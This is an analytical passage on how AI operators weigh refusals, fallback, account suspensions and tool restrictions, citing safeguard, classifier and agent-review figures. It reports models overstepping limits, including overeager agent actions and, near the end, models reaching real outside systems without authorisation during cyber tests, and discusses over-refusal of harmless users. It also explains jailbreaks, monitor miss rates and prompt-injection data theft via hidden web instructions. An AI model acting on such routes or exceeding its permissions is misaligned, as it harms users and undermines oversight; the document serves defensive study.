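If H is 1,000,000 for help with a biological weapon, the right side of the rule is 199 / 300,000, or about 0.00066. The operator should then suspend anyone whose probability of being malicious is above about 0.07%. If H is 1,000 for spam, the right side is 199 / 300, or about 0.66, and the probability threshold is about 40%.

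This is why equally strong flags can justify an account restriction in one case and only a refusal in another. Suppose a user has a 5% probability of being malicious, as accounts with three flags did in the earlier example of biologists and attackers. If the flags concern bioweapons, a suspension prevents an expected 15,000 units of harm (0.05 × 0.3 × 1,000,000) and causes an expected collateral loss of 189 (0.95 × 199). If they concern spam, it prevents only 15 units of harm for the same collateral loss.

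The result also depends on how well the suspension works. If the user can open a new account in two minutes, suspending the old one may reduce leakage by only 2 percentage points. Suppose a milder broad action, two weeks of extra checks on every request, harms an innocent user as much as losing 10 answers and reduces leakage by 10 points. The table gives the probability above which each action is better than a refusal.

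| Broad action | H = 1,000,000 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 0.07% | 40% |
| Suspension that is easy to evade | 1% | 91% |
| Extra checks on the whole account | 0.009% | 8% |

Once the checks are available, the operator has to compare the suspension with them rather than with the refusal. The suspension causes 190 units more collateral loss than the checks and leaks 20 points less, so its threshold for spam rises from 40% to 49%. The operator should escalate gradually, refusing single answers when the probability of malice is below 8%, running the checks between 8% and 49%, and suspending the account above that. For bioweapons, the thresholds are 0.009% and 0.095%. In the earlier example, 1 in 970 accounts with a single flag turned out to be malicious. That rate, about 0.103%, is above both thresholds, so the operator would suspend first even after a single flag.

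An operator with no middle option will therefore suspend some people whom it should only have checked. Goldman describes the same problem for domain name registrars, which can't remove one page from a customer's website and can only disable the whole domain. He concludes that regulators shouldn't force such services to act against violations.

Reviewers can't work through this calculation for every flag. In Goldman's illustration, a reviewer spends a minute on each case, and choosing from a menu of remedies adds ten seconds. That increases the work by more than 15% and gives two reviewers more chances to treat similar users differently. It is more practical to do the calculation once for each category of harm and give reviewers the resulting thresholds.

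### Where the rule can mislead

H is the most important quantity in the rule and the one operators know least about. Nobody has measured the harm of a biological attack in lost answers, and when the threshold is low, a tenfold error in H moves it about tenfold. An operator can sometimes avoid guessing H by calculating how large it must be to justify a suspension. If a user has a 5% probability of being malicious, a suspension is worthwhile when H exceeds about 12,600 lost answers (199 × 0.95, divided by 0.05 × 0.3). The harm from a few spam messages is well below that figure and the harm from a biological attack is far above it, so the operator needs a more exact estimate only for harms in between, such as a fraud that might cheat two people or two hundred.

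H should also include only the harm the assistant adds. If another public model would give the same help, as Anthropic argued in the dispute over Fable 5, cutting the user off prevents less harm, even if the danger is severe.

A more serious objection is that a tiny probability of an enormous harm can justify almost anything. In the earlier example, 1 account in 10,000 belonged to a malicious user. If H is 10,000,000 instead of 1,000,000, the threshold for suspension falls to about 1 in 15,000, so the operator should suspend every account on the service without waiting for any flags. Anyone can get this result by assuming a large enough harm. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades his victim to hand over a wallet by promising an enormous but improbable reward.

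Part of the error is treating Cb as fixed. One person who loses an assistant for two weeks can usually manage, but if a million people lose it on the same day, hospitals and emergency services may lose it too, and the total loss is greater than a million separate inconveniences. Correcting Cb doesn't solve the problem, though, because a large enough H still outweighs it.

A cap is more robust. The operator decides in advance what share of accounts it will suspend in a week, whatever the estimated harm. In the example, a cap of 0.1% would allow 1,000 suspensions. The operator could not suspend all 97,000 accounts with at least one flag, or even all 2,013 with three flags, so staff would need further evidence to choose among those 2,013.

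Any such cap is arbitrary, and it may prevent a wide restriction in an emergency that calls for one. It seems better to treat the cap as the point at which automatic suspensions stop and named people have to decide. The operator can also refuse to suspend any account without evidence about that particular account, so that an enormous H alone would not justify suspending everybody.

Even without extreme numbers, the rule is incomplete because it compares two actions taken now and leaves out the option of waiting. With H at 1,000,000, one flag puts an account above the suspension threshold, so under the rule, suspending all 97,000 flagged accounts is better than refusing 97,000 answers. Waiting for a third flag could be far better still, because it would cut the number of harmless accounts suspended from about 97,000 to about 1,900 and avoid some 18.9 million units of collateral loss. Stopping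 an attacker early prevents a loss of 300,000 units, so waiting is worthwhile unless more than 63 of the 100 attackers would finish before their third flag. Whether to contain first or escalate gradually therefore depends partly on how fast the harm can happen compared with how fast evidence arrives.

A short restriction can give the operator time to collect that evidence. Suspending the 1,913 harmless accounts with three flags for two weeks adds about 381,000 units of loss compared with refusing one answer each. Suspending them for one day, at about 14 lost answers each, adds only about 25,000. If reviewers can tell the attackers from the biologists within that day, the operator loses very little protection, but if they can't, it still faces the same choice when the hold ends.

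Milder restrictions help for a similar reason, as the figures for extra checks suggest, but they usually leak more. For a grave harm, the operator should check how much a milder restriction leaks before favoring it for its low collateral loss.

The rule adds up losses without regard to who bears them, and in the example most of the wrongful suspensions would fall on biologists. An ordinary user has less than a 1% chance of reaching three flags in a single week at any point in a year. A biologist who returned from a two-week suspension would have an 88% chance of being suspended again within a week. The rule counts each suspension as a loss of 200 units, but for the biologist the repeated suspensions amount to something close to permanent exclusion.

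An operator can correct for this by weighting each repeated loss more heavily, so that Cb rises every time a review clears the same person. It can also set a separate cap for each profession it can recognise. Simply raising the threshold for biologists would be risky because attackers would start to describe themselves as biologists. This is one reason for verified access.

People also adapt to the policy, so p, Ln and Lb change after the operator measures them. Besides staying just below the threshold, attackers may use the safeguard against innocent people. Goldman cites malicious complainants who sent bogus notices to get PayPal to ban legitimate creators. Similarly, someone could hide dangerous-looking text in a shared document so that a rival's account with an AI assistant collects flags. A wide response makes this kind of attack more attractive, because the attacker gains much more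 if the operator suspends the rival than if it withholds one answer.

### What attackers and honest users learn from a refusal

The best argument against staying narrow is that every refusal shows an attacker which wording failed, so he can try another. If each new version has a 5% chance of getting through, at least one will succeed 64% of the time in 20 attempts and 90% of the time in 45. This assumes the attempts are independent. The attacker will do better if he learns from his failures, and worse if he keeps meeting the same well-built block. Either way, an operator that measures a narrow restriction's leakage on single requests can badly underestimate what a persistent attacker gets.

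Suspending the account after three refused attempts would cut his chance to 14%. But if he has ten accounts, he can make 30 attempts, which raises his chance back to 79%.

The operator also learns more from a user who disguises a refused request in 20 different ways than from one who asks once. Rephrasing alone is weak evidence of bad intent, though, because honest users often do it.

Wide restrictions, however, can drive honest users away. Goldman warns that any remedy may make people leave or take part less, and says most services would rather rehabilitate a user than banish one. O'Brien and colleagues expect that customers whose applications break in a shutdown may switch to a competitor. If a user leaves for good, the loss continues after the two-week suspension ends, so Cb is larger than the length of the suspension suggests.

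For grave harms, the argument about learning should usually carry more weight, because a single success can be enough to cause the harm. Even then, the operator may not need to suspend anyone. After a few refusals on the same dangerous subject, it can run extra checks on the whole account, which makes each further attempt less likely to succeed but still lets an honest biologist work. For spam, the operator can let people rephrase, because one message that gets through does little damage.

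When legitimate users leave, the evidence for later decisions is also distorted. If half the biologists in the example left the service, the malicious share of accounts with three flags would rise from 5% to about 9%, even with the same number of attackers. An operator that used the new figure in the break-even rule would find wider restrictions easier to justify, and those could drive away more of the remaining biologists.

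## Withholding or replacing a single response

An operator that withholds or replaces a single response leaves the rest of the user's access alone, so each mistake does little harm. The difficulty is that the operator has to check every request, usually within seconds, and then decide what to give the user in place of a flagged response.

### How GPT-5.6's safeguards check an answer

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026 with three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI trains all three to decline dangerous requests themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains how a separate set of monitors then checks conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity:

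1. A fast classifier checks only whether the text concerns one of these subjects. It doesn't judge whether the text is dangerous. A question about how factories make flu vaccines would probably trigger it.
2. A slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, reads the flagged conversations. It compares the answer with a written list of threats and decides which category, if any, the answer belongs to.
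3. If the category is high-risk, the system blocks the answer. The vaccine question would presumably match no such category, and the user would get a normal reply.

For higher-risk uses, Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers as a safeguard. These monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it produces each piece of text. If the classifiers detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then either blocks the rest of the answer or resumes it, in which case the only effect on the user is a delay.

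### What the recall figures leave out

On OpenAI's test set, the whole system caught 94.8% of dangerous cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, a measure known as recall. It therefore missed about one in 19 biology cases and one in five cybersecurity cases. OpenAI made the test deliberately hard, with borderline cases from real traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples, so the miss rates in ordinary use could be quite different.

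OpenAI also lists recall separately for prompts and for generated answers. In cybersecurity, recall is 74.9% for prompts and 79.8% for answers. Overall recall is higher, at 80.6%, apparently because a case counts as caught if either check catches it. Checking the prompt therefore adds less than one percentage point to checking the answer alone, compared with about five points in biology. If the two checks made independent mistakes, together they would miss only about 5% of cybersecurity cases (0.251 × 0.202), but they miss 19.4%.

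Recall does not determine the false-positive rate, since a monitor that blocked every request would have 100% recall. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor with 94.8% recall catches about 95 of them. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless requests, it blocks about 1,000 legitimate questions, and at 2% it blocks about 20,000. OpenAI's published figures are consistent with either rate.

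OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It accepts that this inconveniences harmless users, and lets them retry a prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. But "potentially harmful" can include much dual-use work, so the extra blocks may have stopped many more attackers, many more harmless programmers, or both.

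In OpenAI's published biology tests, Sol avoided unnecessary refusals on 98.9% of harmless prompts, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, and gave safe responses to 94.3% of the most severe prompts, down from 95.8%. The model itself therefore became more permissive, but without a similar figure for the monitors, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a biologist now gets more answers overall.

### What the user gets instead

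Suppose a pharmacology student asks how a toxin damages nerves and how laboratories purify it, and a monitor flags the request. The operator has several options:

- **Refuse.** The student loses both halves of the answer. This is simple to build and gives away the least.
- **Answer the safe part.** The student learns about the nerve damage but not the purification. This works only if the two parts come apart. When someone asks a model to find and fix the flaws in some code, the useful part and the dangerous part are the same.
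- **Regenerate.** The model rewrites its flagged draft under stricter instructions. The student may get a useful partial answer but has to wait for a second attempt, which can also go wrong.
- **Delay.** The system holds the answer while it checks further. A harmless user loses only time, but the operator still needs another action for answers that fail the check.
- **Fall back.** A weaker model answers the whole request.

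Falling back to a weaker model is suitable when the danger depends on how capable the model is. A weaker model may explain a toxin well enough for a student but be of little use to someone building a weapon. Fallback would not prevent the harm if a user asked for a nude picture of a co-worker, because a slightly worse picture does the same kind of harm.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, reports that the classifiers fired so consistently in hacking evaluations that Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8, the older, weaker model that took over. Fallback also slightly reduced safety in simulated conversations, where the whole system scored worse on several measures of good behaviour because some of the replacement models behave less reliably than Fable 5.1.

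The same flag can affect two harmless users very differently. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that people using its apps see a notice and an answer from an Opus model, which stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless they switch back. Developers who reach Fable through Anthropic's programming interface get no answer unless they have set up fallback. They may also have to pay for the refusal. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at that point. It says biology was among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

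### Blocking compared with rewriting

Regenerating a response should disrupt harmless users less than refusing to answer, because it can keep the useful part of the answer. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested both approaches on an open model with 14 billion parameters. They first trained the model to refuse harmful requests, then weakened the refusals by retraining it on harmless general-purpose data. Two known types of jailbreak (a prompt written to get past safeguards) then drew harmful answers half the time, up from 5.8%.

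A monitor then scored every finished answer. In one version of the experiment, the system replaced each flagged answer with a fixed refusal. In the other, it generated a new answer, with instructions to remove harmful help, offer a safe alternative where useful, and otherwise keep the useful content.

| Action on flagged answers | Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
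| None | 50.0% | 10.8% |
| Blocking | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Regeneration | 4.2% | 12.0% |

There were 250 harmless prompts, so the gap between 12.4% and 12.0% is a single prompt. When Guan and colleagues applied blocking and regeneration to the model before its refusals had weakened, the two tied on both measures. Regeneration was also less consistent than blocking across models of different sizes.

This is a weak case for regeneration, but the experiment counted only refusals and didn't measure whether people would find the rewritten answers more useful than a fixed refusal, which is the main reason to rewrite them. The jailbreaks were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted to the monitor might get more through. A stricter threshold was not an easy fix, because aggressive intervention could sharply increase refusals of harmless prompts in the tests with plainly worded harmful requests,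 where there was little harmful compliance left to correct.

Both actions waited for the complete answer, whereas most chat products show text as the model writes it. In a separate test on a larger model, Guan and colleagues measured how early monitors raise an alarm. The best text monitor caught about 95% of harmful answers, with half of its alarms in the first 3.4% of the text, but it also flagged 5.8% of safe answers. A monitor that read the model's activations used much less compute and flagged only 1.7% of safe answers. Its median alarm came 14.3% of the way through, so without a buffer the user would already have read that much of a typical flagged answer.

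Another approach changes the answer while the model is writing it. In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for activation patterns associated with harmful answers and shifts them towards similar patterns from safe answers, leaving other activations alone. They compared it with a safety reminder in the prompt and with two methods that push the model towards refusing, one always and the other only when the prompt meets a learned condition. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen3-8B, on one of two datasets. The last column covers prompts that the model had originally handled safely, in some cases by refusing.

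| Method | Harmful answers | Refusals where the original answer was safe |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 87.3% | 24.8% |
| Safety reminder | 28.9% | 32.6% |
| Conditional push towards refusal | 27.8% | 49.0% |
| Constant push towards refusal | 0% | 96.5% |
| TRACE | 30.6% | 25.4% |

The constant push stopped every harmful answer but made the model nearly useless. TRACE barely changed how often the model refused in this test, and in the five others the refusal rate never moved by more than 1.2 percentage points. However, between 6.2% and 59.2% of harmful prompts still got harmful answers under TRACE, depending on the model and dataset. TRACE also failed to meet one of the researchers' own limits on text quality in three of the six tests.

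Garg and colleagues did not test plain blocking, and they used different models and prompts from Guan and colleagues, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared directly. But when the harm is grave, a method that lets through nearly a third of harmful answers could only supplement a block. It seems more useful when the harm is modest and unnecessary refusals are the main complaint.

### Fable 5's biology safeguards

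Anthropic used fallback on a large scale when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, routing most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Vetted users can instead use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because well-resourced actors might want help with very risky research, and partly because the models had become better at practical science. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

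Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but far more often in some subjects. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz defended the breadth of this decision in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026): "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos. The alternative is Opus." On this view, users who fell back to Opus 5% of the time should compare that with using Opus all the time, as they would have if Anthropic had delayed the launch. Anthropic later gave a similar reason, estimating that a delay would have lasted weeks or months.

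The argument is convincing for the launch. Even biologists got about the same quality of help with biology questions as they had the day before. But the argument weakens the longer a broad block lasts, because a more precise classifier becomes a realistic alternative.

The broad block stayed in place until August, apart from the government-ordered suspension in June. Anthropic then rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and consulted experts inside and outside the company. It produced new training data from these rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to Opus 5, so Anthropic does not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development. It kept the same biology safeguards for Fable 5.1 in September.

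Anthropic did not publish how much leakage the new classifier allows. It said only that it had verified the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The 85% reduction in fallbacks doesn't measure leakage. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 fallbacks a week and 10 of them stopped dangerous requests. The new classifier would cause about 1,500 fallbacks whether it caught all 10 dangerous requests or only five.

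### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts biology requests into four bands: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless but close to the line, and clearly harmless. It intends to block the first two. It also blocks much of the third, which is the safety margin, because its classifier can't place every request accurately.

An example shows why an operator might want a margin. Suppose each request has a true danger level from 0 to 100, and the operator wants to stop every request at 60 or above. The classifier's estimate can be wrong by up to 10 points. With a threshold of 60, the classifier could score a request with a true level of 65 at 58 and let it through. To be sure of stopping every request at 60 or above, the operator has to set the threshold at 50. It will then also block most requests with a true level between 50 and 60 and some between 40 and 50, although all of these are below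 the level it wants to stop.

If retraining cuts the classifier's maximum error to 5 points, the operator can raise the threshold to 55 and still miss nothing. The margin shrinks, and harmless users see fewer blocks. Raising the threshold to 55 without improving the classifier would also reduce those blocks, but some requests with a true level between 60 and 65 would get through.

An outside observer would see fewer fallbacks after either change. Anthropic reports that its August classifier was better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, so at least part of the 85% drop probably came from greater accuracy. Recall figures from before and after the update would show how much.

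The right margin also depends on what the model can do. Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessor, so Anthropic chose a wider margin for cybersecurity. Even so, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in that field. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have and attackers often don't. The classifier still blocks the same search in compiled programs. False positives can therefore fall because the policy permits more, as well as because the classifier improves.

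### Why a mild action can tolerate a poor classifier

The break-even rule explains why Anthropic could launch with such an imprecise classifier. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request does 1,000 units of harm, where one unit is again the loss of one useful answer. A refusal prevents all 1,000 units, but a harmless user who is refused loses 1 unit. Fallback prevents 900 units, because the weaker model gives a tenth of the dangerous help, and a harmless user loses only 0.1 units, because the weaker answer is nearly as good.

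Refusing is better than answering normally if at least one flagged request is dangerous for every 1,000 that are harmless (1 / 1,000). Fallback needs only one for every 9,000 harmless ones (0.1 / 900). A two-week suspension that caused 200 units of harm when the request was harmless, and prevented the same 1,000 when it was dangerous, would need one dangerous request for every five harmless ones. An operator could therefore use fallback with a classifier that is far too inaccurate to justify suspending accounts.

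Of the mild options, refusing is better than fallback once there is more than about one dangerous request for every 111 harmless ones. Compared with fallback, refusing prevents another 100 units of harm per dangerous request but leaves each harmless user another 0.9 units worse off.

Small losses from individual mistakes can still add up. At 0.1 units per request, a biologist who sends 100 requests a week and always gets the weaker model loses 10 units a week, or 520 a year, which is more than the loss from two suspensions. And 0.1 is too low for someone whose research needs the stronger model. The calculation supports a broad fallback as a temporary measure for users in general, but it understates what specialists lose.

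### Error rates of constitutional classifiers

Operators can apply the same logic inside the monitoring system, where the mildest action is to check again. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which learn from written rules about what to allow and block, work this way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that uses very little compute reads the model's activations on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

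The researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, ending on 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment that recorded decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, but the full system would have refused only 0.05% of queries. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have blocked about 110 times as many.

Even if every refusal was a mistake, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, because the system refused no more than 0.05% of queries. This is among the most informative error figures any developer has published, but it covers a narrow set of weapons questions. It doesn't apply to Fable 5, whose classifiers cover much broader subjects and whose 5% figure counts sessions instead of queries.

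Cunningham and colleagues found that their final design refused 0.05% of production queries, compared with 0.073% for their own implementation of the first-generation design. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first generation increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in 5,000 sampled conversations. Comparing that figure with 0.05% suggests an almost eightfold drop, which overstates the improvement.

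The final design's main gains were greater robustness and less additional computing. Testers found 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older design, and the system needed only 3.5% as much additional computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the extra computing is about 1% of what the model itself uses, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. Keeping this figure low matters because the first stage has to screen everything.

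### What still gets through

A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing. It often developed them within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. The testers had help that real attackers would lack, including access to the exact wording of the policy and the safety reasoner's chain of thought. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

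Such jailbreaks make blocking less protective than the recall figures suggest. Suppose an attack needs 20 dangerous answers and the monitor misses 19.4% of them, as in OpenAI's cybersecurity test. If the misses were independent, the chance of getting all 20 on the first try would be practically zero. An attacker who retried each step until it succeeded would need about 103 requests, and the 83 or so blocks would give the operator plenty of evidence for restricting the account. With a reliable universal jailbreak, the attacker might need only 20 requests and trigger no blocks.

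Fixes can work against a known attack. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search let an attacker complete 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark with blocking turned off. With the safeguards on, the attacker completed 10.0% of the tasks, and after further fixes, none. These results concern one attack, whereas the institute kept finding new ones.

Anthropic's results look stronger, although the testers, the subjects and the level of access all differed. An outside bounty programme for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the constitutional classifiers described by Cunningham and colleagues and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. The vulnerability was not universal because it did not produce detailed enough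 answers to all eight target questions.

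## Restricting a tool or a modality

For some risks, the operator can disable the tool or modality that the harm depends on, such as web access, code execution or image output. Withholding dangerous answers, by contrast, works only if a classifier recognises each one. An assistant that can't contact outside servers can't send a user's contact list to a thief, however well the thief disguises the instructions. The operator doesn't have to judge the subject of the conversation or the user's character, and the rest of the assistant keeps working.

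Restricting a tool or modality does little when the risk comes from the model's knowledge or from a user who intends harm. A model that can explain how to make a toxin can do so in text with every tool switched off. A fraudster who loses access to image generation can still ask the model to write persuasive emails.

### Denying an action, narrowing a tool or removing it

Suppose a coding agent tries to upload a log file to a public website while fixing a bug. The operator can deny that one upload but leave network access unchanged, limit access to the company's own servers, or remove it entirely. Denying individual uploads requires judging each attempt well, and limiting access requires a good list of permitted destinations. Removing access requires neither, but it prevents the agent from installing software or reading documentation online.

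Operators often combine these options. By default, according to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the programming agent has no network access and can usually work only within the current project, a closed-off area called a sandbox. The agent needs approval to do anything outside the sandbox.

Lists of permitted actions help only if the entries are specific. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to one of Codex's approval systems, recommends pre-approving exact commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests. It warns against approving every command that starts with "python", since a Python program can do almost anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and that these rules often covered any command run through Python or a similar interpreter.

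### Reviewing an agent's actions before they run

Claude Code originally asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, which suggests that many clicked without reading. Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review give the approval decision to a second model, which can deny one action and leave the tool available.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that immediately runs file searches and other read-only actions, as well as edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside that folder go to a classifier unless a specific rule already allows them. The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

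The classifier judges whether the user authorised the action, a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

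To make this judgement, the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the results of earlier actions because they may contain hidden instructions. But without those results, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

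Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped the user's request, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false positives but lets through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent.

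Anthropic later compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers by replacing one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Their own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap with auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic's fixes reduced the miss rate on these from 12% to 7%.

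An outside test by researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich produced much worse results. They wrote 128 scenarios about tasks such as deleting branches and restarting services, varying how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (19.8%). A language model labelled the actions, with some human checking. The miss rate covers the whole system, so it would include any dangerous actions that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Vague requests also expose the classifier's main weakness, misreading consent. Auto mode will probably do well against plainly destructive commands and much less well when the user's permission is unclear.

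OpenAI's Auto-review lets actions inside the sandbox run freely and sends those that would cross its boundary to a separate reviewing agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

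Trębacz and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate, but the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, so it wrongly denied at most 0.9%. On synthetic tests, it missed 9.7% of overeager actions. It missed only 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload files. Including injections that delete or tamper with data raises the miss rate for injections to 9.8%, mainly because the reviewer rated the extra cases as too minor to block, and the researchers often agreed.

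Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer reads the results of earlier actions. This lets it check where a detail came from, but also exposes it to instructions hidden in those results.

Anthropic paid a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack both products with 72 hidden-instruction scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. Without review, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03% against Sol. Auto-review therefore cut the attack success rate against Sol by about 70%. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without review, so the test provides little evidence about how much protection auto mode adds.

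### When repeated denials stop the agent

After a denial, both systems tell the agent to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. An agent that keeps getting denied may be hijacked or overeager, so both systems eventually stop it. Auto mode does so after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, then hands the decisions back to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. Auto-review interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews within the same turn (the work that follows one user message).

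False positives would be far more disruptive if a single denial ended the session. At auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 500 harmless actions has an 87% chance of at least one false denial (1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰). Currently, each false denial usually leads to just one retry.

A limit on total denials can still stop long, harmless tasks. At the same rate, 5,000 harmless actions would produce about 20 false denials, enough to reach auto mode's limit. A rolling window like OpenAI's avoids this problem, but a hijacked agent could make nine denied attempts in every 50 reviews without triggering the limit, as long as it avoided three denials in a row.

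Codex users can correct a mistaken denial by approving the exact action for one retry, although the reviewer may deny it again. How the agent responds to a denial also matters. In OpenAI's tests, its Astra model never tried to get round Auto-review. In production, another monitor can pause an entire Astra task.

### Lockdown Mode

Any system that reviews actions one at a time will miss some attacks. If the same poisoned web page hijacked 1,000 agents, a reviewer that missed 0.7% of attacks would let about seven through. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode instead blocks many of the routes through which stolen data could leave.

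In a typical theft, the assistant opens a page containing hidden instructions to find something private, such as a password in the user's email, and then to open a web address that contains the password. The attacker's server records the address as soon as the request arrives. When browsing is limited to stored copies, no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker receives nothing. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* calls the tool restrictions deterministic, meaning they apply every time and don't depend on a classifier's output.

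The user gives up a good deal in return:

- live web browsing, so search results may be old or missing;
- images from the web, and sometimes any images in ordinary replies;
- deep research, which produces long reports from many sources;
- agent mode;
- network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor;
- file downloads for data analysis;
- on personal and self-serve business accounts, live connections to outside services and changes made through connected apps, where these conflict with the mode's protections. Personal finance and shopping features stop working too.

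Image generation, file uploads and memory still work. Users can also switch the mode off for one chat, so someone who handles confidential files can look up live train times without losing the protection in other chats.

The restriction fits the risk well because data theft requires a channel for sending data out, and most of the features the user loses could serve as one. But hidden instructions can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and cause a wrong answer. OpenAI also warns that data may leak through apps that remain enabled, and the mode doesn't affect Codex's network access. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users, which seems right, since someone who uses ChatGPT mainly for recipes would lose live browsing to protect data they never gave it.

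### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

In October 2026, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its earlier restriction had covered only cybersecurity evaluations, all of which it stopped on 23 July, the day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected.

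The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem after deliberately leaving internet access on. In nine of its 43 test runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

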